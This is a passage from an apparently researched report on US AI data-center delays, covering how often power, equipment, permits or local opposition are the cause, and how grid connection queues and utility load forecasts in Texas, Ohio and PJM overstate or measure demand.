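Northern Virginia has longer waits but fewer documented empty buildings. Dominion Energy, the main utility there, said in 2024 that connecting a large data center would take one to three years longer than before, and that some connections would take up to seven years. These waits do not show that finished buildings lack power, because a developer facing a seven-year wait can delay construction or build elsewhere.

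In a formal complaint, Amazon has accused a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway of denying it enough power for four data centers in Oregon. As the complainant, Amazon had an interest in blaming the utility, but a complaint against a named supplier over named sites is easier to check than a remark on an earnings call.

### Late for lack of equipment, concrete or a pipeline

A finished building can also lack power even when the grid is ready, if its electrical equipment hasn't arrived. A utility can't energize the site until the switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, is in place. An interviewee in Construction Dive (2026) called electrical equipment with long delivery times the biggest bottleneck, with waits "often at 40 to 60-plus weeks".

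Weather can delay a site too. In November 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a data-center developer was running late. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind had held up concrete work for about two months at a site Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. The site is near a 225 MW gas-fired power plant, according to Lockwood, who maintains a public list of large AI data centers, but having a plant nearby did not prevent the delay.

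The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press commentary from October, adds shortages of workers and gas turbines to the list. It also quotes the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, who wrote that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline. Inexperience will presumably delay some of their projects, and developers have an incentive to blame the utility for delays they caused themselves.

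Project Jupiter, the largest stalled site, combines several of these problems. It is a campus planned for the cloud company Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle will supply computing to OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Oracle sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, a force majeure notice, citing delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract when events outside its control prevent it from doing what it promised.

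The campus was supposed to generate its own electricity from natural gas instead of using the grid, but it had no gas pipeline. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), state regulators refused the pipeline twice, and its expected start moved from August 2026 to February 2027. Oracle was considering trucking in gas at about four times the cost, as it already did at a site near Salt Lake City.

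Project Jupiter was short of power because a regulator had refused a permit for its fuel supply, not because of the country's power plants or the queue for the grid. It is uncertain how much computing the delay will hold back. Work on the site began in the last quarter of 2025. The first building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and at that pace the first building in New Mexico would be ready between February and April 2027. If the pipeline meets its new date, the gas may arrive at about the same time as the chips. The notice protects Oracle financially if the pipeline is delayed again, so Oracle had reason to send it even if it expected only a short delay.

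### How far Stargate has got

Project Jupiter is one of seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, found construction at all seven in April 2026. Together, the sites were planned to have more than 9 GW of capacity by 2029, close to the peak demand of New York City.

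| Site | Planned capacity | Main source of power | Progress in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | 0.3 GW operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Roofing of first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants built by the developer | Steel frame and roofing |
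| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Some land cleared |

It is hard to tell from outside whether a data center is running, as Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene shows. Epoch first estimated that 0.6 GW was operating there, because four of the eight buildings looked complete. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational, a figure that covers only the computing equipment. Epoch reckons that this corresponds to about 0.3 GW once cooling and other loads are included, and it halved its estimate on April 23, six days after publication.

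Satellite images show roofs and chillers but not whether servers are switched on. Two buildings that looked finished on March 24 were probably not running until late May. The delay could have come from a lack of chips or a lack of power, but two months is also a normal time for finishing the installation.

Abilene has grown quickly since. Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said on September 10 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of computing equipment, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the last two buildings were running by November 1, which would bring the total to 824 MW, or the full 1.2 GW with cooling. Epoch inferred that date from the pace of the earlier buildings, so it is less certain than the delivery of the first six. At full size, the site would have as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips, about 5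 percent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The site's first building is a small test of whether chips arrive soon after power is available. Oracle began bringing in racks in June 2025, when the building was nearly complete and its chillers were in place. Epoch dates full operation to about September 26, roughly three months after the first delivery. An existing 200 MW substation had enough capacity for the racks, and chips did not delay the building for long. However, OpenAI and Oracle could get priority from Nvidia, so a smaller customer with a ready building might have waited longer for chips.

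The other six sites had no capacity in operation in April, but they were not necessarily stalled. Five were due for completion at the end of 2028, and most had been under construction for less than a year. The sixth, Lordstown, is mainly a server factory and has no completion date. At least three of the seven sites use on-site gas to avoid long waits for a grid connection. This suggests that grid connections were slow where developers wanted to build, and that a rich developer could find another source of power.

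OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with the builder, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900 MW. That capacity changed tenants, but a tally of abandoned plans might list it as lost.

### How much announced capacity arrives late

The most widely quoted estimate of delays comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, which tracks 777 data-center projects above 50 MW announced since 2024. Wang (2026) wrote in *Data center outlook* in February that developers had scheduled at least 16 GW, in about 140 projects, to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW or so showed no visible progress, although a typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 percent of the expected capacity was delayed, and another 10 percent of projects postponed their opening dates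 with little notice. Wang concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity might be late.

This is a forecast, not a count of data centers that missed their dates. It may be too low even on its own premises. If none of the 11 GW had started construction by late February, hardly any of it could open in 2026, and the delayed share would be nearer 70 percent. Presumably some of those sites had started without Sightline noticing, or would be built faster than usual.

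The estimate also does not show that power was the cause. Nearly half of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, and a project that also has no tenant or construction crew has other reasons to be late. Press accounts of the estimate emphasized different causes. TechSpot (2026) named electrical equipment and access to power, while *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) also named community opposition. Wang told Latitude Media that local resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition". None of these accounts breaks down the late gigawatts by cause.

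Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) cites figures from the property broker CBRE showing that North American supply grew by 36 percent while vacancy fell to 1.4 percent. Capacity under construction fell by nearly 6 percent from a year earlier, which the article attributes partly to power constraints. Low vacancy is consistent with a shortage of powered shells and is evidence against a surplus. If chips had been the only thing missing, landlords should have had more finished space to let, although the vacancy rate does not count space that tenants rent and leave empty.

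Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reports for the broker JLL that companies "absorbed" 25 GW in North America in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Much of this was probably space reserved in unfinished buildings rather than new computing capacity, since the total is not far below Epoch's figure of 30 GW for all the world's AI data centers. Developers had also moved to "frontier" markets, meaning places outside the established clusters, which made up 77 percent of the construction pipeline. A long wait in Virginia or Santa Clara therefore slows the industry less than it would if developers had to stay there.

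### Counting cancellations, and assigning a cause

Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them (88 percent) directly to local opposition. Mills reported the figures in an article about an "energy wall", but they suggest that local opposition stopped or delayed most of these projects. She does not explain how Goldman found the projects, how long a delay had to be to count, or what happened to the other ten.

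Other trackers report very different totals because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has "blocked or delayed". Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 of them, worth about $130 billion, for the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The two counts add up to at least 120 by the end of June, well above Goldman's 76 by October. Probably either Goldman used a stricter definition of delay or some projects appear in both of Data Center Watch's quarters.

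Counts of outright cancellations are much lower. The research service Heatmap Pro found 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW in total. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects blocked or stalled in 2025. McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that the research firm Relae found 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

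Relae's breakdown is useful because a rejection or a ban is a public decision with a date and a vote, while a withdrawal is harder to interpret. A developer who faces angry residents, a four-year wait for a grid connection and a hesitant lender may withdraw and let the residents believe they stopped the project. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to know whether the project would have gone ahead without the opposition, and for most withdrawals only the developer knows that.

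The tracker Data Center Watch includes only disputed projects, so its totals cannot show how important opposition is compared with slow connections or missing transformers. Refusals are also more likely to be reported than power delays. A council meeting with 300 residents makes the local news, but a developer may never disclose that its utility won't supply power before 2031. If Goldman relied on public reports, its 88 percent figure is probably too high.

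*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the carbon-management company Carbon Direct, is more systematic. It identifies cancelled projects, sorts them by type of cancellation and opposition, and codes the arguments that residents made. This can establish what opponents said, but it is weaker evidence of why a council voted as it did, and weaker still of why a developer gave up.

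The dollar totals deserve less attention than the project counts. They add up planned investments, and most of that money had not yet been spent. A developer who fails in one county may also propose nearly the same building in another.

### Whether residents object because of electricity

If people oppose data centers because they expect higher electricity bills, a power problem could be behind the refusals. Data Center Watch's first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists higher utility bills among the reasons for opposition, alongside water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who said the cost of grid improvements falls on "the people, the consumers of the utility", not the developer.

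McAvoy's complaint is about who pays, which is a separate question from whether a region has enough power. A region with plenty of power plants could still charge households for a data center's new substation. Building more plants would not resolve the complaint, and might make it worse if customers had to pay for those too. A rule that charged developers the full cost would do more to address it.

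Many disputes also have several causes. In Michigan, developers withdrew a rezoning application for a $1 billion data center in December 2025, after months of protest. Latitude Media lists the complaints as water use, strain on the grid, environmental damage and a lack of transparency. Such a list doesn't show whether the project would have survived if residents had been sure their bills would not rise.

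Slow grid connections can also create local opposition. A developer who cannot get a connection may build a gas plant on the site, and residents who would have tolerated the data center alone may object to the power plant. TechSpot notes that on-site generation and large utility works can provoke further resistance. If the project is then delayed or cancelled, the slow connection and the opposition are both causes, and a tracker that records only one is incomplete.

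### Moratoria and the 2026 elections

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and proposals for statewide moratoria appeared in 14 states that quarter. Maine came closest to enacting one when its legislature voted to pause permits for large data centers, but the governor vetoed the bill. No statewide moratorium had become law when Techstrong IT reported the veto. Local governments moved faster. Seattle adopted a one-year pause that affected several proposals, and dozens of other places approved pauses or restrictions.

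Opposition does not always stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The data center is now a Stargate site. Lordstown, Ohio, which has another Stargate site, banned future data centers. The number of opposition groups that Data Center Watch tracks rose from 396 to 833 in early 2026, but only to 843 by the next report.

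Data centers became an issue in the November elections. In August, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Democrats competing to propose tougher restrictions and Republicans retreating from an industry they had long championed. Several places voted on ballot measures about data centers. Afterwards, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, was among those who called for action, and some leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium on new data centers. The effect on the vote is less clear. Planetizen, McLaren's publication, summarized a Daily Yonder report that found mixed results in rural counties with data centers.

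Local refusals cannot explain why chips were idle in 2025, because a project that needed zoning approval in 2026 would usually have opened in 2028 or later. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 and beyond are more exposed to new rules. Local refusals may yet become the main limit on American data centers, but in 2026 they mostly removed capacity planned for the end of the decade.

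### The cases sorted by cause

The table sorts the cases by what each one lacked. Two of them come from The Week. Local permits held up a Microsoft project in Michigan, and work on two Google data centers in Finland stopped for an environmental review after a local outcry.

| Case | Size | What was missing | Meaning of "power is the bottleneck" that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty, Santa Clara | 48 MW | Utility upgrade | Slow grid connection |
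| Stack, Santa Clara | 48 MW | Utility upgrade | Slow grid connection |
| Amazon, Oregon | Four data centers | Power that Amazon says the utility denied it | Slow grid connection, possibly too little generation |
| CoreWeave, Denton | One site | Concrete work, after bad weather | Shortage of powered shells |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Permit for a gas pipeline | Refusal |
| Microsoft, Michigan | One project | Local permits | Refusal |
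| $1 billion project, Michigan | One project | Rezoning | Refusal |
| Google, Finland | Two data centers | Environmental review | Refusal |
| Abilene expansion | 0.9 GW | OpenAI, which Microsoft replaced | None |

Refusals account for four of the nine cases, slow connections for two or three, and a late building for one. No case clearly shows a shortage of generation. Reporters picked these cases because they were interesting, so the fractions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Refusals also lead in Goldman's much larger count, at 76 of 86, but Goldman gives no cause for the other 12 percent.

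The order changes if only capacity that could have been running by the end of 2026 counts. Project Jupiter's first building would probably not have been ready, and the rezoning in Michigan came too early in that project to affect capacity by then. That leaves four cases in Santa Clara, Oregon and Denton, three of which involve a utility that could not or would not deliver enough power to a particular place. The two whose size is known total 96 MW of computing equipment, less than an eighth of what Abilene alone was due to have running by November.

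## What grid connection queues count

A slow grid connection left the two buildings in Santa Clara empty. One kind of connection queue, the large-load queue, lists data centers waiting for electricity, along with factories and other big users. Another, the generator queue, lists power plants and batteries waiting to supply the grid. Press reports quote queue sizes in hundreds or thousands of gigawatts, often without explaining which queue they mean. The largest numbers in the debate come from the generator queue, so they don't measure how common delays like the one in Santa Clara are.

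### How a power plant gets connected

A developer who wants to build a power plant applies to the regional grid operator or, where there is none, to the local utility. As with a data center, the operator studies which grid upgrades are needed and assigns their cost, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) explains. The first study estimates the cost of upgrading the wider network, and a later one estimates the cost of connecting the plant to it. The developer can withdraw after either estimate or accept both and sign an interconnection agreement. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the first study, according to Works in Progress.

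A connection queue can shrink quickly. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., reports in *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026) that one group of applicants started with 306 projects in January 2024. The group had 216 projects left by the second phase of studies and 130 by the third. Another 96 projects had withdrawn in the six months before the first phase began.

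Many projects withdraw because of the connection cost they are quoted. Connection costs averaged $373 per kilowatt for projects that withdrew and $73 for completed projects, according to research cited in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026). For a 100 MW plant, that is about $37 million versus $7 million. Developers cannot know the cost before the study, so for years it made sense to apply early, often without land or financing, to find out.

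One developer's withdrawal can also raise costs for the others. If ten projects share a new line and three leave, the operator has to repeat the study and may divide the cost among the remaining seven, some of which then leave too. Heidari argues that such chain reactions are built into the system, and finds that withdrawals do come in bursts, the largest at 67 times the region's monthly average. However, bursts would also occur if many developers faced the same decision deadline, or if a policy change hurt every wind project. Withdrawals clustered by technology in all seven regions that Heidari tested, which fits the simpler explanation of a shared cause at least as well as a chain reaction.

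In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered grid operators to study projects in groups, collect larger deposits and charge penalties for withdrawing. Developers now seem to give up on hopeless projects sooner. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, reports that projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024.

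### The generator queue's size, wait and completion rate

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard national count every year. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition, the queue held 2,061 GW of generation and storage at the end of 2025. That was 10 percent less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Solar (773 GW) and storage (749 GW) made up almost three quarters of the total. Natural gas made up only 253 GW, but had grown by 86 percent in a year.

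Developers never build most of the capacity that enters the queues. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had withdrawn. About 10 percent was still waiting, so less than a quarter would be built even if developers completed all of it. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

Plants that began operating in 2024 and 2025 had taken a median of 5.2 years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for those that opened between 2000 and 2007. This figure includes the time to get permission and build the plant. Developers who signed connection agreements in 2025 had waited a median of well over three years for them. The 5.2-year figure covers only completed projects in regions with usable data.

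### Why 2,600 GW says little about data centers

According to Mills, Goldman Sachs's October 2026 report cites roughly 2,600 GW of proposed generation and storage waiting for grid connections, and a median of roughly five years from application to operation. The five-year wait matches the laboratory's latest edition, but the total appears to be almost three years old. PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023* gave the same total, with the same comparison to twice the country's existing capacity. Mills adds that many of the projects may never be built.

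An up-to-date total would not help much, because it measures how many companies would like to sell power. It could be large in a region with no data centers, and small in one where data centers had taken all the spare power and nobody had proposed a new plant. If the queue measured unserved demand, it should have grown between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, when demand from data centers was rising quickly, but it shrank by about a fifth.

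Rule changes can change a queue's total more than anything that happens in the electricity market. Wilson (2026) reports in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* that PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had closed the queue to new requests while it worked through a backlog. After it reopened, 715 new projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for study. Neither the fall nor the new round of applications measures how much PJM's power problem eased or worsened.

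The five-year wait applies to a data center only if it needs a new power plant. The amount of new capacity that starts up each year is a more useful measure of how fast supply is growing. In 2025, 50 GW reached commercial operation, 481 GW entered the queue and 733 GW withdrew, according to Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes*.

### Who can ask for a large connection, and why they ask twice

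The large-load queue is closer to what people mean when they talk about data centers waiting for power. It is also newer and less standardized. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, compared the rules and found no common definition of a large load. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sets the threshold at 75 MW for a single site, while Dominion and Southern Company set it at 50 MW. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, has no fixed threshold. Adding up their lists would therefore mix different kinds of customers, even without any double counting.

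Requesting a grid connection has usually required little from developers. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* that joining the queue in Texas took only an information form. A successful request can be worth a lot because land sells for more with a promised connection. So some developers apply before they have a customer, and some apply in several places for the same project to see which utility answers first.

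Double counting can happen even if every applicant is honest. Suppose a cloud company wants one 500 MW data center and invites three developers to bid. Each developer asks a different utility for 500 MW, because a bid isn't credible without a connection date. The queues now hold 1,500 MW of requests for 500 MW of demand. None of the utilities can see this from its own list, and the cloud company has no reason to tell them.

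### Texas has more requests than it could ever serve

ERCOT, which supplies about 90 percent of the electricity used in Texas, has the most quoted large-load queue. The queue stood at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reported that it had passed 410 GW by April 2026, after one utility, Oncor, submitted a batch of requests. In August, Governor Greg Abbott put it at about 474 GW, roughly 90 percent of it from data centers. The total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has served, and more than fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

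ERCOT's breakdown for April 2026, reproduced in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, is more informative than any of these totals.

| Stage of request, April 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 |
| Approved to connect but not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

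Nearly three quarters of the capacity had no studies, and just over 1 percent, or 5.9 GW, was operating. That figure is on the high side because, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), it adds up each site's highest recorded draw, and those peaks did not all occur at the same time.

A request without a study may still be for a real project. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, told the operator's board that some of these requests might be speculative and others might be stuck in utilities' backlogs, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. ERCOT often knew little more than the requested size, the date and a rough location. The 321 GW therefore includes both speculative projects and projects waiting for an engineer to review them, in unknown proportions, and only the

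waiting projects would suggest that connections are slow.

ERCOT has since begun to sort these requests under a process called Batch Zero, which Texas regulators approved in June 2026. It will study the qualifying requests together instead of one at a time. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to Texas legislators, shows about 205 GW eligible as of July 28. Of this, 65 GW qualified as "base load", the category for projects whose earlier studies met ERCOT's criteria. Most of the rest would receive a yearly allocation of megawatts for 2028 to 2032, depending on what the grid could carry. Another 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 20 GW dropped out because nobody had submitted the required computer model of the site.

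About 41 percent of the requested capacity passed the first screen. That is still more than twice the state's record demand, so it is hard to believe as a forecast. But each eligible project had at least paid for engineering work, so the list was not made up entirely of one-page forms.

The utilities' own lists are also hard to interpret. AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030, 88 percent of it from data centers. It separately reported 78 data-center requests totaling 52 GW. Although AEP asks applicants for proof of funding, control of a site, money for construction and a list of any overlapping requests, ERCOT counted only 22 GW across all of Texas that had met its planning requirements and were still waiting for approval to connect. A contract with a utility evidently comes well before permission to draw power. AEP also warns that the timing depends on available resources.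 CenterPoint, the utility for the Houston area, expected 14 GW of its requests to qualify for Batch Zero, according to Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*.

### What happened in Ohio when requests cost money

AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas, provides the best-known test of how many applicants are serious. In March 2023, it stopped taking on new data centers in central Ohio because requests had exceeded what its transmission lines could carry. Developers kept applying, and their requests grew to more than 30 GW.

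In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved new terms over the objections of large technology companies. For up to 12 years, a new data center above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less. It must also show that it can afford this, and pay a fee if it leaves early. A developer who reserved 500 MW at each of two sites, intending to build on only one, would owe payments on at least 850 MW. When AEP Ohio reopened the process on these terms, requests totaled about 13 GW, less than half the earlier amount.

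The 17 GW drop is an upper limit on how much of the demand was imaginary, though it is usually read as the actual amount. Some of the demand surely was imaginary, but the two figures measure different things. The first built up during a pause of more than two years, when a request cost little and could not lead to a connection. The second covers only developers who were still interested under stricter terms. In between, a genuine developer might have moved to another state, built a gas plant on its own site, or decided that 12 years was too long to commit to in such an uncertain market. The drop also shows how sensitive the list was to price.

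AEP Ohio may supply less than the remaining 13 GW, because developers who can afford the deposit can still fail to find a tenant, lose a zoning vote or build more slowly than they planned.

### Turning 100 GW of requests into expected load

To estimate future demand from a queue, a planner has to subtract duplicate requests, projects that will withdraw, and capacity that finished sites will not use. Developers usually request the most power a campus could need, including later buildings and a safety margin, so a completed site may draw much less than its request.

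Suppose that 40 percent of 100 GW of requests are duplicates, which leaves 60 GW. If half of that capacity is withdrawn, 30 GW gets built. If the finished sites' peak draw is 70 percent of what they requested, the grid has to supply 21 GW. These percentages are invented for illustration, because utilities rarely publish the real ones, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| | Mostly serious requests | Middle case | Mostly speculative requests |
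|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are duplicates | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the remainder that withdraw | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Peak draw as a share of the request | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Expected load from 100 GW | 48 GW | 21 GW | 5 GW |

None of these assumptions is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of ten. Data from Ohio and Texas suggest that 48 GW is too high but give little basis for choosing between 21 GW and 5 GW. Ohio kept roughly 43% of its queued capacity after applicants had to commit money, and Texas found about 41% of its queued capacity eligible for study. Neither figure accounts for later withdrawals or partial use.

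A planner who removes duplicate requests from a queue and then applies a historical withdrawal rate subtracts the duplicates twice. A developer who files in three places and builds in one will withdraw the other two requests, and the historical rate already includes such withdrawals. Applying the 13 percent completion rate from the generator queue to data centers would be worse, since solar farm and data center projects fail for different reasons.

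ERCOT considered using a rate based on how many large computing sites had opened on schedule. It instead recommended counting the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, according to Data Center Frontier. That avoids guessing at a percentage, but any forecast based on those projects still depends on how strict the entry conditions are.

### How phantom requests delay real ones

A developer with money, land and a tenant may still have to wait behind others who have none of these, because the utility has to process their requests too. When the utility studies the developer's request, it may assume that a 1 GW project ahead in the queue will be built, conclude that the transmission lines will be full, and charge the developer for an upgrade. If the 1 GW project is then withdrawn, the utility has to redo the study.

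According to Works in Progress, longer waits and less predictable prices give applicants more reason to file early and in several places, which lengthens the wait further. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) make a similar point about large loads in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, and attribute much of the congestion to low technical and financial entry requirements.

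A queue made up mostly of speculative requests would be weak evidence of huge unmet demand but fairly good evidence of slow connections. In that case, deposits, fees and group studies would shorten the wait for serious applicants without new power plants, although those applicants would still need transformers and lines to be built. The totals don't separate the delay caused by speculative requests from the delay caused by construction. Measuring each would require comparing the waits of similar projects before and after a utility removed speculative requests from its queue, and Ohio's new terms are too recent for many data centers to have gone through the whole process.

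Sorting the requests also takes time. On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered regulators to verify data-center projects, including their ownership, public funding and water use, before letting them advance. ERCOT still issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a client note from the law firm Baker Botts. But Utility Dive reported that ERCOT planned to audit hundreds of proposals by December 10 before the study could continue and connections could resume. Developers who had met every requirement had to wait while officials checked the other projects. Part of the delay was political, since a project's water use doesn't affect whether the grid can supply it.

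### Federal rules for large loads

FERC's 2023 reforms applied to generators. Large electricity users had mostly dealt with local utilities under state rules, which is one reason the conditions vary so much. In October 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider regulating large-load connections itself.

FERC responded in June 2026 with orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, according to Heidari. Each had 30 days to report whether its region would have enough generation for large loads, and 60 days to defend its existing connection rules or propose new ones. Five of the six asked FERC to suspend the second deadline. It agreed, but limited the suspension to 90 days.

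These orders came too late to affect waiting times in 2024 or 2025, and they do not apply to ERCOT, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction on this matter. Ghosh and colleagues think significant improvements in large-load connections are unlikely for another two to three years. In their plan for a new AI data center, the site runs on gas turbines and batteries at first, and grid power arrives after 48 to 60 months.

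## How utilities forecast data-center demand, and how far off they may be

Utilities turn connection requests into load forecasts, which are estimates of how much electricity their customers will use in future years. Regulators use these forecasts to decide which power plants and lines to approve. Courtney Hjaltman, a Texas utility commissioner, said that every decision she and her colleagues make depends on the forecast being accurate, according to The Texas Tribune. The forecasts matter for the argument about AI because a predicted power shortage is usually forecast demand minus planned supply, so a forecast that is too high makes the predicted shortage too large.

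### How PJM makes its forecast

PJM starts with a statistical model of ordinary demand. The inputs include weather, employment, household income, industrial output and the efficiency of air conditioners (Mooney, 2026, *Inputs and Modeling*). For its January forecast, PJM (2026) ran the model with 31 years of weather data, so that one unusually hot summer would not distort the result.

A model based on past demand misses data centers that haven't been built, so PJM asks utilities every July which large customers they expect. It reviews the answers in the autumn and publishes the forecast in January, according to the research company Modo Energy. PJM removes existing data centers' electricity use from the historical figures to avoid counting it twice.

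PJM then reduces the demand that utilities report. It treats a project as firm if the customer has signed an agreement for electric service or construction. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auction, the market that pays power plants to be available at times of highest demand. PJM counts other projects only in later years, and then only part of their demand. Unless a utility can justify different figures, PJM also assumes that a data center will use 70 percent of its capacity, and it allows at least three years for the site to reach full demand.

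Suppose a utility reports a firm 300 MW data center. PJM would count 210 MW of it. If demand rose steadily over three years, PJM would count only 70 MW after the first year, which may be too low for AI data centers. The first building at Abilene went from its first racks to full operation in about three months, though the whole campus took more than a year. If the 300 MW site filled up within a year and used 90 percent of its capacity, it would draw 270 MW, almost four times the 70 MW PJM would count at that point.

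PJM also compares the total with national projections, because the regions together cannot get more data centers than the country as a whole. For the 2027 forecast, it plans to add an independent data-center forecast and an informal review by the states. Utilities will have to say whether each developer controls its site, has permits and has made financial commitments.

In its January 2026 forecast, PJM was more cautious about the next few years than it had been a year earlier, but it expected more growth after them. It cut its figure for 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because it now required firm commitments, and made no cuts beyond 2032. PJM expected its summer peak to rise by 66 GW in ten years, to 222 GW in 2036. In the 2025 forecast, the peak took 15 years to reach 220 GW, according to PJM's summary.

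PJM's forecast also implies that nearly all the growth will come from customers whose demand hardly varies, such as data centers. Annual energy use rises by about 582,000 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to 66 GW running day and night all year, which matches the rise in peak demand. The growth is also concentrated in a few places. Half of PJM's zones grow by 1.6 percent a year or less, while the fastest grows by 6.4 percent.

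### The Texas forecast that its own author doubted

Texas law requires ERCOT to base its forecast largely on what utilities report. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) filed a preliminary forecast of 368 GW of demand in 2032, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW set in 2023. Its chief executive said at the time that he expected less growth. ERCOT later wrote that few stakeholders considered the figure credible for market planning.

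According to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), ERCOT builds its demand forecast by combining an economic forecast with estimates for electric vehicles and rooftop solar. It then adds large customers with contracts and those listed in "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for expected demand. Large customers accounted for more than 250 GW of the total, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Large sites were already drawing 5.9 GW, so their demand would have to grow more than fortyfold in six years to match the forecast.

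Part of the forecast was wrong within months. It put the 2026 peak at about 112 GW, while ERCOT's own near-term estimate was 90.5 to 98 GW, as Utility Dive reported. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that demand averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week of August 22. A peak is higher than a weekly average, but a peak of 112 GW would have been 50 percent higher, which is unlikely in a week when air conditioners run day and night.

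The state regulator decided in June 2026 to correct the forecast by counting the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, as ERCOT had recommended. The alternative in ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) was to discount the utilities' figures based on the share of large computing sites expected to draw power by March 2026 that had done so. This would have used real results, but from a short period, and it might have counted a site that was three months late as a failure.

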